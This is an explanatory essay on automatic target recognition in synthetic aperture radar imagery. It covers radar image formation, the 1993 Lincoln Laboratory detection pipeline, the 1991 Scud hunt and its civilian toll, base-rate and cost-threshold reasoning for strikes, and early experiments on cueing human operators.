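# Automatic target recognition in synthetic aperture radar and the people who act on it

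## What radar images show and why their reading is automated

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes gathered along a flight path or an orbit into a detailed image of the ground or the sea. Aircraft, drones and satellites carry it, and it works at night and through cloud. Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects of interest in sensor data and assigns them a class, such as "tank" or "oil tanker". Armed forces use the two together to look for vehicles, launchers and aircraft, and surveillance agencies use them to look for ships. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) dates research on the combination from the 1978 launch of Seasat-A, the first satellite to carry such a radar.

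Much of the software's output goes to an operator, who reads it and must act on it. A wrong label can lead to a strike on the wrong vehicle, or mean that nobody looks for a launcher. The subject therefore includes how people use the software's output as well as the radar itself.

### How the image forms

A radar sends out its own pulse and records what comes back, so unlike a camera it works in the dark. Its waves are about a centimetre to a metre long, far longer than light waves, and they pass through cloud, but trees can block the shorter ones. According to NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?*, waves of about 3 cm, which are used for high-resolution imaging, mostly reflect off the leaves at the top of a broadleaf forest. Waves of about 23 cm reach the branches and trunks but give only medium resolution. The sharpest radar images may therefore not show a vehicle under trees at all.

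The "synthetic aperture" makes the radar image sharp. An ordinary radar can separate two objects side by side only if its beam is narrow, and a narrow beam requires a long antenna. According to NASA, a satellite using 5 cm waves would need an antenna about 4,250 m long to resolve 10 m on the ground.

The way round this is to let the motion of the satellite stand in for the missing antenna. Take a real antenna 10 m long, at a distance of 850 km from the scene. The width of its beam on the ground is the wavelength times the distance, divided by the antenna's length:

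0.05 m × 850,000 m ÷ 10 m = 4,250 m

Each point stays in the beam while the satellite flies roughly that far, and the radar collects thousands of echoes from it in that time. The distance r to the point shrinks and then grows as the satellite passes, and the phase of the echo (where the wave stands in its cycle) shifts with it, by −4πr/λ, where λ is the wavelength. From the flight path, a computer can work out the sequence of phases each point on the ground should produce. To image one point, it uses that point's sequence to line up the echoes, then adds them. Echoes from the chosen point reinforce one another, while those from its neighbours largely cancel.

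The resolution along the flight path is then half the length of the real antenna, 5 m in this example, at any distance. A shorter antenna gives finer resolution because its wider beam keeps each point in view for longer. Across the flight path, the radar separates objects by the arrival time of their echoes, and the resolution is c/2B, where c is the speed of light and B is the span of frequencies in the pulse. A span of 500 MHz gives a resolution of 30 cm.

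### Why people find the image hard to read

A pixel in a SAR image records how strongly a patch of ground reflected the radar pulse back to the sensor, and its position depends on how far the patch was from the radar. Neither is something the eye is used to. NASA's rules of thumb for reading radar images begin with the warning that interpretation "is not straightforward". Calm water looks black because the pulse bounces off it and away from the sensor. Rough ground looks bright, and wet rough ground looks brighter still. Much of the energy a vehicle reflects comes from a few very bright points, so it tends to look like a small cluster of dots with no clear outline.

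Tall objects appear in the wrong place in radar images. The radar looks down from the side, so the top of a tower is nearer to it than the foot, and the echo from the top arrives first. This makes the tower appear to lean towards the sensor, an effect called layover. Younis (2021), in teaching slides for a European Space Agency course, describes it as an inversion of the image geometry. Layover is worst in cities. Umbra's *Image Interpretation*, a satellite operator's guide for its customers, explains that echoes from street, façade and roof can merge into one very bright patch. The far side of a tall object is in shadow, and no signal returns from it. Capella Space, another operator, points out that tilting the radar further from the vertical reduces layover but lengthens the shadows.

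Speckle is a grain that covers the whole image. Each resolution cell holds many small reflectors that the radar cannot separate. Their waves add up in some cells and cancel in others, so an even field of grass looks mottled. A second pass under identical conditions would reproduce the speckle exactly, so it isn't random noise. Averaging several looks at the same scene smooths it but loses some detail.

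The biggest problem for recognition is that a vehicle's signature (the pattern of its echoes) changes with the angle of view. When the vehicle turns a few degrees, different corners and plates face the radar. Zhou and colleagues note that even fairly small changes in azimuth (the horizontal direction of view) or depression angle (the angle below the horizontal) can change which parts dominate the signature. Images of one type of vehicle then differ more from each other and less from images of other types. An open hatch, a turned turret or a net over the hull can have a similar effect.

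### One vehicle, three stages

In 1993 Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the design that later work treats as the classic one. In *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*, Novak, Owirka and Netishen tested it on 339 target images and 5 km² of clutter, which means radar returns from trees, buildings and other things that are not targets. Radar camouflage covered 162 of the targets. The radar could resolve details of about 30 cm, enough to show the flagpole on a golf green.

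It first meets the detector, a quick test that the software applies to the whole image at a coarser resolution of 1 m. The detector compares the brightness X of each cell with that of 80 cells in a frame around it. A gap between cell and frame keeps the target's own echoes out of the comparison. If μ is the average of the frame and σ its standard deviation, the cell counts as a possible target when

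(X − μ) / σ > K

with K a threshold that the engineers choose. Say the surroundings average 10 units with a standard deviation of 2, and K is 4 (the figures are invented). The howitzer passes if its cell exceeds 18. Park it by a ragged hedge, where the average is 14 and the standard deviation 4, and the same gun needs more than 30. A vehicle can escape, in other words, by standing next to something bright and uneven.

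This kind of test is called constant false-alarm rate, or CFAR, because in principle a given K produces the same rate of false alarms in dark and bright terrain. That holds if the brightness of the clutter follows a bell curve, and Novak and colleagues concede that at high resolution it typically doesn't. *An Architecture for Semi-Automated Radar Image Exploitation*, a later Lincoln Laboratory paper by Sisterson, Delaney and colleagues (1998), illustrates the consequences. Their detector averaged 170 false alarms per square kilometre, with many more badly crowded areas than random scatter would produce. In the 1993 trial, K was deliberately set low to keep as many targets as possible. The detector produced about 30 false alarms per square kilometre and still missed 18% of the camouflaged vehicles.

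If the detector flags the howitzer, it passes a square of ground about 37 m on a side, now at full resolution, to the discriminator, which is meant to filter out natural clutter. The software slides and rotates a vehicle-sized rectangle over the square until it encloses the most energy. It then measures how much the brightness varies, how much of the total power is in the brightest 5% of pixels, and whether the bright pixels clump together.

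To measure clumping, the software takes the 50 brightest pixels and counts how many two-by-two boxes it needs to cover them. A tree in one of the Lincoln images needed 41 boxes because its bright pixels were scattered, while a rooftop needed 21. The measure is the base-2 logarithm of the number of pixels divided by the number of boxes, which gives 0.29 for the tree and 1.25 for the roof. Man-made objects score high, which is also a weakness of this stage. *Discriminating Targets from Clutter* (Kreithen, 1993) describes the ideal discriminator as one that passes only man-made objects, but that would still include buildings and bridges. This stage cut false alarms tenfold, to 3 per square kilometre, while the share of camouflaged vehicles retained fell from 82% to 75%.

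The remaining objects go to the classifier, which compares each one with stored pictures of a tank, an armoured personnel carrier and a howitzer. Because a vehicle's radar signature changes with angle, each vehicle needs 72 pictures, one for every five degrees of rotation, and those cover only one depression angle. If no picture matches with a correlation of at least 0.7, the classifier discards the object as clutter. Otherwise it labels the object as the vehicle in the best match. Of the camouflaged howitzers that reached the classifier, it labelled 71% as howitzers, 13% as personnel carriers and 16% as clutter.

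At the end of the chain, the system had kept 70% of the camouflaged vehicles, with about 0.3 false alarms per square kilometre. It correctly named 85% of the vehicles it kept, or about six in ten of all the camouflaged ones. For vehicles without camouflage, the paper reports 100% at every stage, but the engineers had set the thresholds on the same images, so the figure doesn't show how well the system would do on new ones. The false-alarm density is also uncertain, because it amounts to only one or two objects over 5 km². The 70% result depended on a radar that records several polarizations (orientations of the wave). When Novak and colleagues used a single polarization at the same false-alarm density, the system kept only 24% of the camouflaged vehicles.

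Later stages of this chain cannot recover what an earlier stage discarded, so an operator who looks only at marked places will never examine the missing howitzer. False alarms also reach the operator labelled as specific types of target. In the 1993 trial, the classifier labelled all the clutter it failed to reject "armoured personnel carrier".

### Finding, naming and deciding

Detecting an object means establishing that something target-like is at a given place. Classifying it means assigning a broad type, such as a tracked vehicle, and identifying it means determining the particular model of tank or even the individual tank. Dudgeon and Lacoss define the terms roughly this way in *An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition*, though they add that "usage is not consistent". In early papers, "detection" often covered only the quick first test, but it now tends to include the removal of clutter.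 Detection rates from 1993 and 2023 may therefore measure performance on different tasks.

ATR software can cue a person by marking places in an image to examine, with or without a suggested name, or it can make the decision itself and send its label straight to a weapon or a report. The same classifier can do either, and its designers may want both. In *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020) list both fewer deaths from friendly fire and support for autonomous platforms among the purposes of ATR. Sisterson and colleagues described the Pentagon's SAIP, a cueing system in which trained image analysts decided each target's type.

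Whoever decides, person or program, can be right or wrong in the same ways. A hit is a real target marked as one, and a miss is a real target left unmarked. A false alarm is a non-target marked as a target, and a correct rejection is a non-target left alone. Suppose that two operators each go through 200 small images, of which 100 contain a launcher, with these invented results:

| | Operator A | Operator B |
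|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80 | 53 |
| Misses | 20 | 47 |
| False alarms | 10 | 2 |
| Correct rejections | 90 | 98 |
| Sensitivity (d') | 2.12 | 2.13 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.22 | 0.99 |

Operator A looks far better on hits and operator B on false alarms. The last two rows, which come from signal detection theory, show that they tell launchers from non-launchers equally well. Let H be the share of targets an operator marks and F the share of non-targets, and let z(·) turn a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Then

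d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d', measures how well the observer separates targets from everything else. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the observer requires before saying "target", and a higher value means more caution. For operator A, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d' is 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12. Operator B is simply more cautious than A.

The distinction matters for judging any aid to an operator. Marks on a screen might help people see better, which raises d', or might just make them readier to say "target", which lowers c and increases both hits and false alarms. Readers can't distinguish these effects in a study that reports only hits.

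Calculating F requires a count of non-targets, but open country has no definite number of places without a launcher. Engineers who test wide-area search therefore report false-alarm density, the number of false alarms per square kilometre searched.

### Why armed forces automate the reading

The most obvious reason to automate the reading of radar images is their volume. Sisterson and colleagues planned for the radar on Global Hawk, a large American reconnaissance drone. The radar's designers expected it to cover 140,000 km² a day, roughly the area of North Korea, at a resolution of about 1 m. It would deliver 3 million pixels a second, and a vehicle 7 m long and 3 m wide would fill a couple of dozen of them.

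Satellites have added to the flow of radar images. The Finnish company ICEYE had put 84 radar satellites into orbit for itself and its customers by 20 October 2026, according to Portal Obronny's *Kolejne satelity ICEYE już na orbicie* (2026), a Polish report that draws on a company press release. ICEYE says it builds 50 satellites a year and plans to build 100 a year from 2027. Ruitenberg (2026), in *ICEYE to double radar-satellite capacity by late 2027 as demand surges*, links the expansion to orders from European militaries. Launches are running behind the stated output, at about 25 a year. The total rose by 14 in a little under seven months, from 70 after a launch on 30 March, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ICEYE launches six SAR satellites for sovereign intelligence and Earth observation missions* (2026).

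The images are also getting finer. The satellites launched in March resolve 25 cm, and the generation ICEYE announced in November 2026 is meant to resolve 11 cm, according to *Iceye's Fifth Generation SAR Satellite Built for 11cm Resolution* (Jewett, 2026). An image of the same area would then have about five times as many resolution cells to search.

None of this shows how much ground the satellites image in a day or how much of the imagery anyone reads. ICEYE's chief executive promises governments "answers in minutes instead of days", but that is a sales claim. ETN's *ICEYEn uudet satelliitit tarkentavat 25 senttiin*, in the Finnish trade press, noted that the announcement gave neither the interval between passes nor the delay in delivery. Vendors' estimates of unread imagery should be treated with the same caution, because the firms that make them usually sell products meant to solve the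 problem.

Analysts are scarce, and their limited attention is as much a constraint as their numbers. Sisterson and colleagues write that people can use context and a sense of purpose to interpret images accurately in difficult circumstances, but cannot examine large volumes of high-resolution imagery in near real time for long. Algorithms can process all of it but are poor at using context.

Even so, automation reduces the amount of reading but doesn't eliminate it. At 0.3 false alarms per square kilometre, the best figure from the 1993 trial, 140,000 km² a day would produce 42,000 false alarms, or about 29 a minute. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from 5 km² to a whole country and mixes two resolutions, but it suggests why the detector's raw output, which is a hundred times larger, would be useless.

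The last reason is time. A transporter-erector-launcher (TEL), the vehicle that carries and fires a mobile ballistic missile, can drive away soon after a radar has imaged it. Studies that Sisterson and colleagues cite concluded that an analyst had to send a report less than five minutes after the first image of the launcher, but existing systems then took five to fifteen minutes. The designers gave the computers two of those five minutes. A new image arrived about every minute and two analysts shared the work, so each had two minutes to check the marks on a scene, decide what the objects were and send the report.

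## The 1991 Scud hunt and the cost of misses and false alarms

In the 1991 Gulf War, American-led coalition aircrews spent six weeks trying to destroy Iraqi missile launchers before they drove off. Investigators could not confirm afterwards that the aircraft had destroyed any. The fullest official account is the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993). Civilian and military staff compiled it from interviews, command-post logs and intelligence files, but had no access to Iraqi records.

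### Six weeks of looking

Iraq's main missile was the Al-Hussein, a Soviet Scud that Iraqi engineers had modified to fly about 600 km. It carried less than 180 kg of explosive, and at least half were likely to land more than 2 km from the target. Lieutenant General Charles Horner, who ran the air campaign, called the Scud "a lousy weapon", according to the US Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents*. Officials in Washington were mainly worried that Arab states might leave the coalition if Israel struck back. After the first eight missiles fell on Israel on 18 January, these officials put Horner under enormous pressure to find the launchers.

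His planners had expected Iraq to fire from fixed sites, which bombers could hit on the first night. If it used mobile launchers instead, they expected its crews to take hours to launch, as Soviet crews did, and to use few decoys. Iraq never fired from the fixed sites. It had about 36 mobile launchers, by the best American estimate, and had probably sent most of them into hiding by the end of August 1990. Its crews cut the set-up time sharply and took their orders by landline or courier, so there was little radio traffic to intercept.

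The aircraft therefore had to wait in the air. On the night of 23 January, four F-15E fighter-bombers circled fifteen to twenty minutes' flight from the western launch areas, with eight more on alert. If four hours passed without a launch or a report, they bombed another target connected with the missiles, and four more aircraft replaced them. The F-15E was the obvious choice because it carried both a SAR and an infrared system that shows warm objects in the dark.

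More than 80% of the launches came at night, when crews could see the flame from far away. Orbiting crews saw a launch on 42 occasions, but they seldom located the vehicle well enough to attack it. On 9 February, two F-15Es were on station when Iraq fired a missile at Israel, and two more closed in within five minutes, but none of them found the launcher. A launcher could be five miles away ten minutes after firing, so an aircraft had to search 78 square miles, according to Air Force Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*.

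The F-15E's radar was too coarse for the Scud hunt. The sharpest map it could make in regular service had pixels 8.5 feet (2.6 m) across (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997, *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar*). A Scud launcher is about 13.3 m long and 3.3 m wide, so it would cover roughly five pixels by one, about the same as a fuel tanker of similar length.

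Infrared sensors were not much better. In late 1990 the Air Force had flown several types of strike aircraft at night against a real Scud launcher. The crews had its precise coordinates, but it was still "virtually impossible to find", especially when the missile was lying flat. The US Air Force survey's staff concluded that the crews had faced a basic limit of their sensors. An F-15E crew generally couldn't find a launcher even when told that a missile had just left a particular square mile.

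Some people did not blame the sensors alone. The Israelis complained during the war that coalition pilots were too cautious, since they usually stayed above 15,000 feet and circled near the launch areas, not over them. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, thought a veteran F-15E crew had a fairly good chance if it knew the launcher's position to within a kilometre or two. That is hard to reconcile with the experience of crews who had a square mile to search. Either way, crews needed someone to give them the position, and in 1991 nobody could do so reliably.

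### What the crews hit

By the end of the war, aircrews had reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, including 51 claimed by A-10 pilots, and special forces had claimed at least nine more. These claims add up to more than twice the number of launchers Iraq is thought to have owned. At least nineteen launchers survived the bombing. Iraq declared them to the United Nations after the war, and UN inspectors destroyed ten and confirmed that the Iraqis had destroyed the other nine.

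Some of the "launchers" were decoys. Iraq had bought a number from East Germany and made its own copies. UN observers on the ground could not tell the best of them from real launchers beyond 25 yards. Others were ordinary vehicles, particularly tanker trucks. On 30 January the American command showed reporters a videotape from an F-15E mission as proof of success, and said it showed at least three mobile launchers, and possibly seven. The survey's staff judged that the vehicles were far more likely to be commercial fuel trucks.

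The Gulf War Air Power Survey found that most, and possibly all, of the roughly 100 launchers reported destroyed had been decoys, tankers or other objects with a similar signature. The Department of Defense later repeated this finding, but it was quoting the survey, so this isn't independent confirmation. The UN inspectors are a better check because they worked inside Iraq. According to Air Force Magazine, they found no hard evidence that air attacks had destroyed any mobile launcher.

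The evidence doesn't rule out a few real kills, and the survey's staff allowed that there may have been a handful. The patrols may also have made Iraqi crews fire less often, since aircraft can disrupt launches without hitting anything if crews think they might be found. Launches averaged 4.7 a day in the first week and 1.5 a day over the rest of the war, though they picked up again towards the end.

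Aircrews, not recognition software, identified these targets. They looked at a radar map or an infrared picture and decided what the objects were, usually at night and in a hurry. The episode is therefore poor evidence of how well ATR works, but it made a strong case for funding its development. Kipphut, writing on air force doctrine, describes defence against such missiles as a leading issue after the war. See and colleagues cite the lack of Scud kills to explain why the Pentagon had begun to emphasise technology for locating and identifying mobile launchers, including ATR.

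The Pentagon's missile-defence programme paid for a sharper mode for the F-15E's radar. The Air Force tested it in Florida in 1995 on a real Scud launcher, with a German truck of similar layout parked nearby to make the launcher harder to identify. Researchers used the images in a 1997 experiment on whether marks on the screen help people find a launcher. Iraq's decoys could fool an inspector at 25 yards, and they may well have fooled software of that period too.

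### Who pays for each error

A missed launcher endangers the people its missile is aimed at, and if it escapes it can fire again. On 9 February the F-15E crews had radar, infrared and a clear view of the launch, but the missile still flew on toward Israel. On 25 February a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American military personnel and injuring about 100 (US Department of Defense, 1996). Most of Iraq's other missiles did little damage, so the average harm from a miss was low, but the worst case was very bad.

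A false alarm wastes a sortie at the least. The hunt took up nearly 20% of all F-15E sorties in the war. About 215 strikes were reported as attacks on mobile launchers, and crews using infrared and radar spent much of that effort on trucks and decoys. On another 1,000 or so patrols, crews looked for launchers but attacked something else. Air Force Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* gave a total of 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, while the US Air Force survey counted about 1,460 strikes. The counts differ mostly because the larger figures include support aircraft and the patrols that bombed other things. It is hard to say what the coalition lost by this diversion, because it had more aircraft than it needed.

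Searching for a target can also reveal the searcher. Early in the hunt, commanders sent AC-130 gunships, which find their targets with infrared and low-light television. One of them dodged an Iraqi missile so violently that it had to go back to the United States for a major overhaul, and the gunships took no further part in the hunt. Any search carries this kind of risk, and every false mark that an aircraft goes to inspect adds to it.

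Some false alarms killed people. According to the survey, tanker trucks on the way to Jordan or Basra "paid a severe price" because they looked like launchers in infrared. Some Bedouin may also have been attacked, since a long heated tent in a cold desert resembles a missile under canvas. The survey doesn't give a death toll. Jordan protested during the war that raids on the highway from Baghdad to Amman had killed four Jordanians and an Egyptian and hit nine oil trucks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jordan Complains Key Refugee Route Is Being Bombed*. Human Rights Watch collected accounts from truckers, including one of a night attack on a convoy of 28 vehicles.

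These deaths should not all be attributed to misread sensors. The American government said the Jordanian drivers were breaking UN sanctions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jordan Buries War Dead, Disputes U.S. on Oil Cargo*, and some crews may have known they were attacking trucks. MERIP's *Calculating Collateral Damage* (1991) reported an American officer's claim that trucks with civilian cargoes could not be distinguished from those carrying military supplies. That problem is different from mistaking a tanker for a launcher, and a better vehicle classifier would not solve it.

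The bombing of the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad, also known as the Ameriyya shelter, shows the same limit more starkly. Two F-117s hit it on 13 February, killing 200 to 300 civilians by Human Rights Watch's estimate. The bombs struck the intended building, which American intelligence had listed as a command post, but the planners did not know that civilians were sheltering inside.

False alarms can also be friendly troops. On 17 February 1991, an American Apache helicopter crew using a thermal sight mistook two US Army vehicles for Iraqi ones and killed two soldiers. The attack was not part of the Scud hunt, but US and British commandos could have been mistaken for targets in the western desert, where aircraft were looking for launchers.

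### Why most marks in a wide search are false

Suppose software searches 140,000 km² in a day, the area planned for the Global Hawk drone, and that area contains 100 launchers. If the software marks 90% of the launchers and produces 0.1 false alarms per square kilometre, it will mark 90 launchers and 14,000 other things, so only about 0.6% of its marks will be right.

In general, if there are N launchers in an area A, the software marks a share D of them, and the false-alarm density is ρ, then

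share of marks that are true = DN / (DN + ρA)

Half the marks are true when the number of false alarms, ρA, equals the number of true marks, DN. In the example, that requires a false-alarm density of 90 ÷ 140,000, or about 0.00064 per square kilometre, which is about one false alarm in every 1,600 km².

The assumed performance is generous. Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997), in *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*, tested their system on 30 km² of clutter. It detected just over 80% of targets with 0.1 false alarms per square kilometre. Before the final classifier, it detected 90% with about 1 false alarm per square kilometre. The lower figure rests on only three false alarms, so the true density could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.3. To show with 95% confidence that a system had reached 0.00064 per square kilometre, engineers would have to run it over some 4,700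 km² of clutter without a false alarm.

The number of launchers matters as much as the quality of the software, and so does the area, as the table shows. Every row uses an assumed detection rate of 90%.

| Search | Launchers present | False alarms per km² | True marks | False marks | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140,000 km² | 100 | 0.1 | 90 | 14,000 | 0.6% |
| 140,000 km², density as measured at 90% detection | 100 | 1 | 90 | 140,000 | 0.06% |
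| 140,000 km², with about as many launchers as Iraq had | 36 | 0.1 | 32 | 14,000 | 0.2% |
| 78 square miles (203 km²), ten minutes after a launch | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 20 | 4% |
| One square mile (2.6 km²), just after a launch | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 78% |

With the same error rates, the software's marks are almost always wrong when it searches a whole country but mostly right when it searches one square mile around a fresh launch. How reliable a mark is therefore depends on where the software was looking and why. A satellite or patrol that detects a launch can improve the odds that a mark is right more than extensive work on the classifier can.

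### When a mark is worth acting on

Whether a 4% or a 78% chance is good enough depends on what the operator means to do about it. Let p be the probability that the mark is a real target. Let C_FA be the cost of acting on a false alarm and C_miss the cost of leaving a real target alone, and count the right decisions as costing nothing. Acting is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. It is better to act when

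(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

The threshold depends only on how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. If a wrong strike is 20 times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%. If a wasted second look is a fiftieth as bad as a miss, the threshold for taking one is 0.02/1.02, or about 2%. A mark that easily justifies another image can therefore fall far short of justifying a strike.

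With these costs, an average mark from the wide search above doesn't justify even a second look, because only 0.6% of the marks are true. To justify one, the false-alarm density would have to fall from 0.1 to about 0.03 per km². To justify a strike, it would have to fall to about 0.00003 per km², or four or five false alarms in the whole 140,000 km². The marks in the square mile around a launch would justify another look but not a strike.

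Software can rank the marks so that an operator can start with the strongest. A second look also brings new evidence. If it kept 90% of the real launchers and only 1% of the false marks, it would leave 81 launchers and 140 other objects, raising the share of true marks from 0.6% to 37%. But this assumes that the second look makes its mistakes independently of the first, which would often have been false in 1991. A tanker truck that resembled a launcher on radar could also resemble one in infrared, and a good decoy was built to pass this kind of check.

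The rule also works only if p is a real probability. A classifier's score of 0.95 means a 95% chance only if about 95 in 100 marks with that score prove to be targets, in the area and conditions of the search. The rule also assumes that every strike on a real launcher succeeds. If only half of such strikes would destroy the launcher in time, acting avoids only half of C_miss on average, and the 95% threshold rises to just over 97%.

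Someone has to choose the costs, and in 1991 Horner and the officials in Washington in effect disagreed about C_miss. To him a missed launcher meant a small, badly aimed warhead, while to them it might mean Israel entering the war. The people who choose the ratio also tend not to be the ones harmed by the errors. Commanders heard about every missile that landed, but a dead driver on the road to Amman might appear in their records as a destroyed launcher. Under that pressure, I would expect thresholds to drift down without anyone deciding to lower them.

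### Civilian lives as a cost

Many people will object that civilian lives cannot go into a ratio like this at all, partly because there is no common unit for a truck driver's death and a missile that may or may not hit anything. The moral objection seems to me more serious. A formula that only adds up harms leaves out the difference between killing someone by mistake and failing to prevent a death. It also leaves out the fact that the driver gains nothing from the safety of the barracks his death was supposed to protect.

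The usual reply is that anyone willing to strike without complete certainty has already accepted a ratio, which can be calculated from the threshold. A threshold of p implies that a wrong strike is p / (1 − p) times as bad as a miss. A commander who would strike at 80% is therefore treating a wrong strike as four times as bad as a missed launcher, even if he wouldn't describe it that way. If he treated a wrong strike as infinitely bad, the threshold would be 100%, which no identification from the air can reach. He could then never strike, which some people would accept but an air force that continues bombing does not.

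I think the reply is right that commanders can't avoid the trade-off, and it is useful to state the ratio openly so that others can dispute it. At a ratio of 20 to 1, about five of every hundred strikes made right at the threshold would hit something other than a launcher, such as a fuel truck. Anyone who finds that unacceptable can ask for a higher threshold.

However, the reply doesn't show that a strike is justified once p passes the threshold. Calculating the ratio a policy implies doesn't justify the policy, and the driver's complaint stands whatever the result. The rule is safer for ruling out strikes than for approving them. A strike that fails it on the commander's own figures should not go ahead, but one that passes must still meet the legal duties that apply before any attack.

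## Experiments with cued radar images, 1980 to 1998

A false mark on a radar image does no harm if the operator looks at it and rejects it. The value of marking targets therefore depends largely on whether people can tell correct marks from false ones, and whether they find more targets with marks than without. American researchers had begun testing this by 1980. See and colleagues reviewed that research in the report on their own 1997 experiment, in which people looked for a Scud launcher with and without software assistance.

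### How many false marks are too many

In 1980, Fulkerson asked observers to find missile sites, depots, convoys and armoured battalions in SAR images. In the cued images, one mark always covered the real target, and one, four or eight other marks were false. According to See and colleagues, cueing made the observers significantly faster and more accurate only when there was a single false mark. Fulkerson still put the limit at four false marks, because the results with four did not differ significantly from those with one. This argument is weak, since the results with four did not differ significantly from those without cueing either. The observers said afterwards that more than four false marks distracted them, but that too few were disconcerting.

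Jauer and others (1986) got a clearer result from a simulation of aircrew tasks. Operators designated the right target with a probability of 0.67, both unaided and with software that produced three false alarms per image. The probability rose to 0.90 with one false alarm per image and 0.93 with none, a difference that was not significant. Jauer's team advised designers to aim for at most one false alarm per image. However, the conditions also differed in radar resolution, and it isn't clear from the review whether the unaided operators had images as sharp as the others.

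Becker, Hayes and Gorman (1991) asked whether people would want such software. Their observers looked at infrared images with symbols over the possible targets and rated the tactical value of 16 imaginary recognisers, with hit rates from 30% to 90%. Only two scored above 50 out of 100, and neither scored above about 60. Those two had hit rates of 70% and 90% and produced no more than one false alarm per image. In a second experiment, cutting false alarms below one per image did not raise the ratings, but a better hit rate did. These ratings are opinions and don't show how many targets anyone would have found.

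The studies disagree most about the effect of three or four false marks. Fulkerson thought this number tolerable, but it cancelled the whole benefit in Jauer's simulation. The difference in targets may explain some of the disagreement, since an observer looking for a battalion can probably dismiss a mark on a lone bush faster than one looking for a single truck. See and colleagues concluded from the literature that software works best with a hit rate of at least 70% and no more than four false alarms per image, which is hard to reconcile with Jauer's result at three.

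A limit on false marks per image is also of little use for judging a wide search, because it depends on how much ground the image covers. The radar maps in the 1997 experiment were about 600 m on a side, so one false mark per map amounts to about 2.7 per square kilometre. The Lincoln Laboratory system of 1993, at 0.3 per square kilometre, would have put a false mark on about one such map in nine. Any of these researchers would have called that rate excellent, but it would produce far too many false marks for analysts searching a whole country.

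### Four boxes and a launcher

The images in the 1997 experiment came from the Florida test flights of the F-15E's sharper radar mode. Each pixel covered about 1.2 by 1.8 m, so the launcher was roughly ten pixels long. The launcher, the German truck (about 9 m long) and a Soviet communications van (about 7 m long) were usually within 45 m of one another.

The crews flew over three sites. One was open ground with low vegetation and bare sand, and another was a road beside a line of tall trees. The third had the most clutter, with bushes and young pines scattered 1.5 to 15 m apart. No tree hid a vehicle at any site, but the pines produced echoes and shadows of their own.

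See and colleagues recruited twelve volunteers at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. Unlike the trained interpreters whom Israeli researchers later studied, none of the volunteers had used radar operationally, though nine had taken part in earlier experiments with SAR images. See's team told them that three bright, closely spaced echoes were the best sign of the target group, and that the launcher stood out mainly by its length. For each image, the volunteers clicked on what they thought was the launcher and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. A click counted as correct if it fell within ten pixels of the launcher's centre.

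Each volunteer saw 180 images with four white boxes on them and the same 180 without boxes. Half of the volunteers saw the images with boxes first. All of them could hide the boxes by pressing a button, and they could choose an object outside the boxes.

The boxes came from a simpler system than Lincoln Laboratory's three-stage one. It had a similar detector and a routine that grouped neighbouring bright pixels. The researchers left out its classifier because they lacked the images to train it. The software flagged up to 51 places in an image, and the researchers kept the four with the strongest contrast, so a box meant only that something stood out from the ground around it.

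In a third of the images, all four boxes were on clutter. In another third, one box was on the launcher and one was on the German truck. In the rest, the boxes covered all three vehicles. The table gives the share of correct answers and the mean confidence.

| | Open ground | Beside trees | Scattered pines | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without boxes | 95%, 5.1 | 80%, 4.2 | 63%, 3.1 | 79%, 4.1 |
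| With boxes, all images | 94%, 5.0 | 83%, 4.5 | 62%, 3.8 | 79%, 4.4 |
| Every box on clutter | 100%, 5.1 | 61%, 4.0 | 51%, 2.5 | 71%, 3.9 |
| Boxes on launcher and truck | 95%, 4.9 | 91%, 4.9 | 53%, 4.3 | 80%, 4.7 |
| Boxes on all three vehicles | 86%, 5.0 | 96%, 4.6 | 82%, 4.6 | 88%, 4.7 |

Overall, the boxes made no difference to accuracy, which was 79% with or without them. They didn't save time either, as correct answers took an average of 5.4 seconds without boxes and 5.5 seconds with them. The boxes added about a second on open ground, where people hardly needed help, and saved a little less than a second among the pines.

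See and colleagues had expected the boxes to help. They suggested that the software's hit rate of 67% may have been too low, since earlier studies had found benefits at rates of about 70% and above. But the 67% resulted from their own design, which used equal numbers of images for the three patterns of boxes, two of which had a box over the launcher. The evidence for the 70% figure is also weak, because it comes mainly from Becker's opinion ratings and from experiments in which people named ships.

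Sensitivity was the same too, with a mean d' of 1.8 in both conditions. The formula for d' given earlier needs a false-alarm rate, which this experiment could not supply because every image contained the launcher. The researchers instead used a version for choosing one object out of M:

share correct = ∫ φ(x − d') Φ(x)^(M−1) dx

Here x is how launcher-like the real launcher looks on a given occasion, φ is the bell curve, and Φ(x) is the chance that any one other object looks less launcher-like than x. The integral is the probability that the launcher looks more launcher-like than every other object. The researchers set M at 3, for the three vehicles, so 63% correct among the pines gives a d' of 1.0. If observers were also considering four trees, M would be 7 and the same 63% would imply a d' of about 1.7. The comparison between images with and without boxes is more reliable than the d' values.

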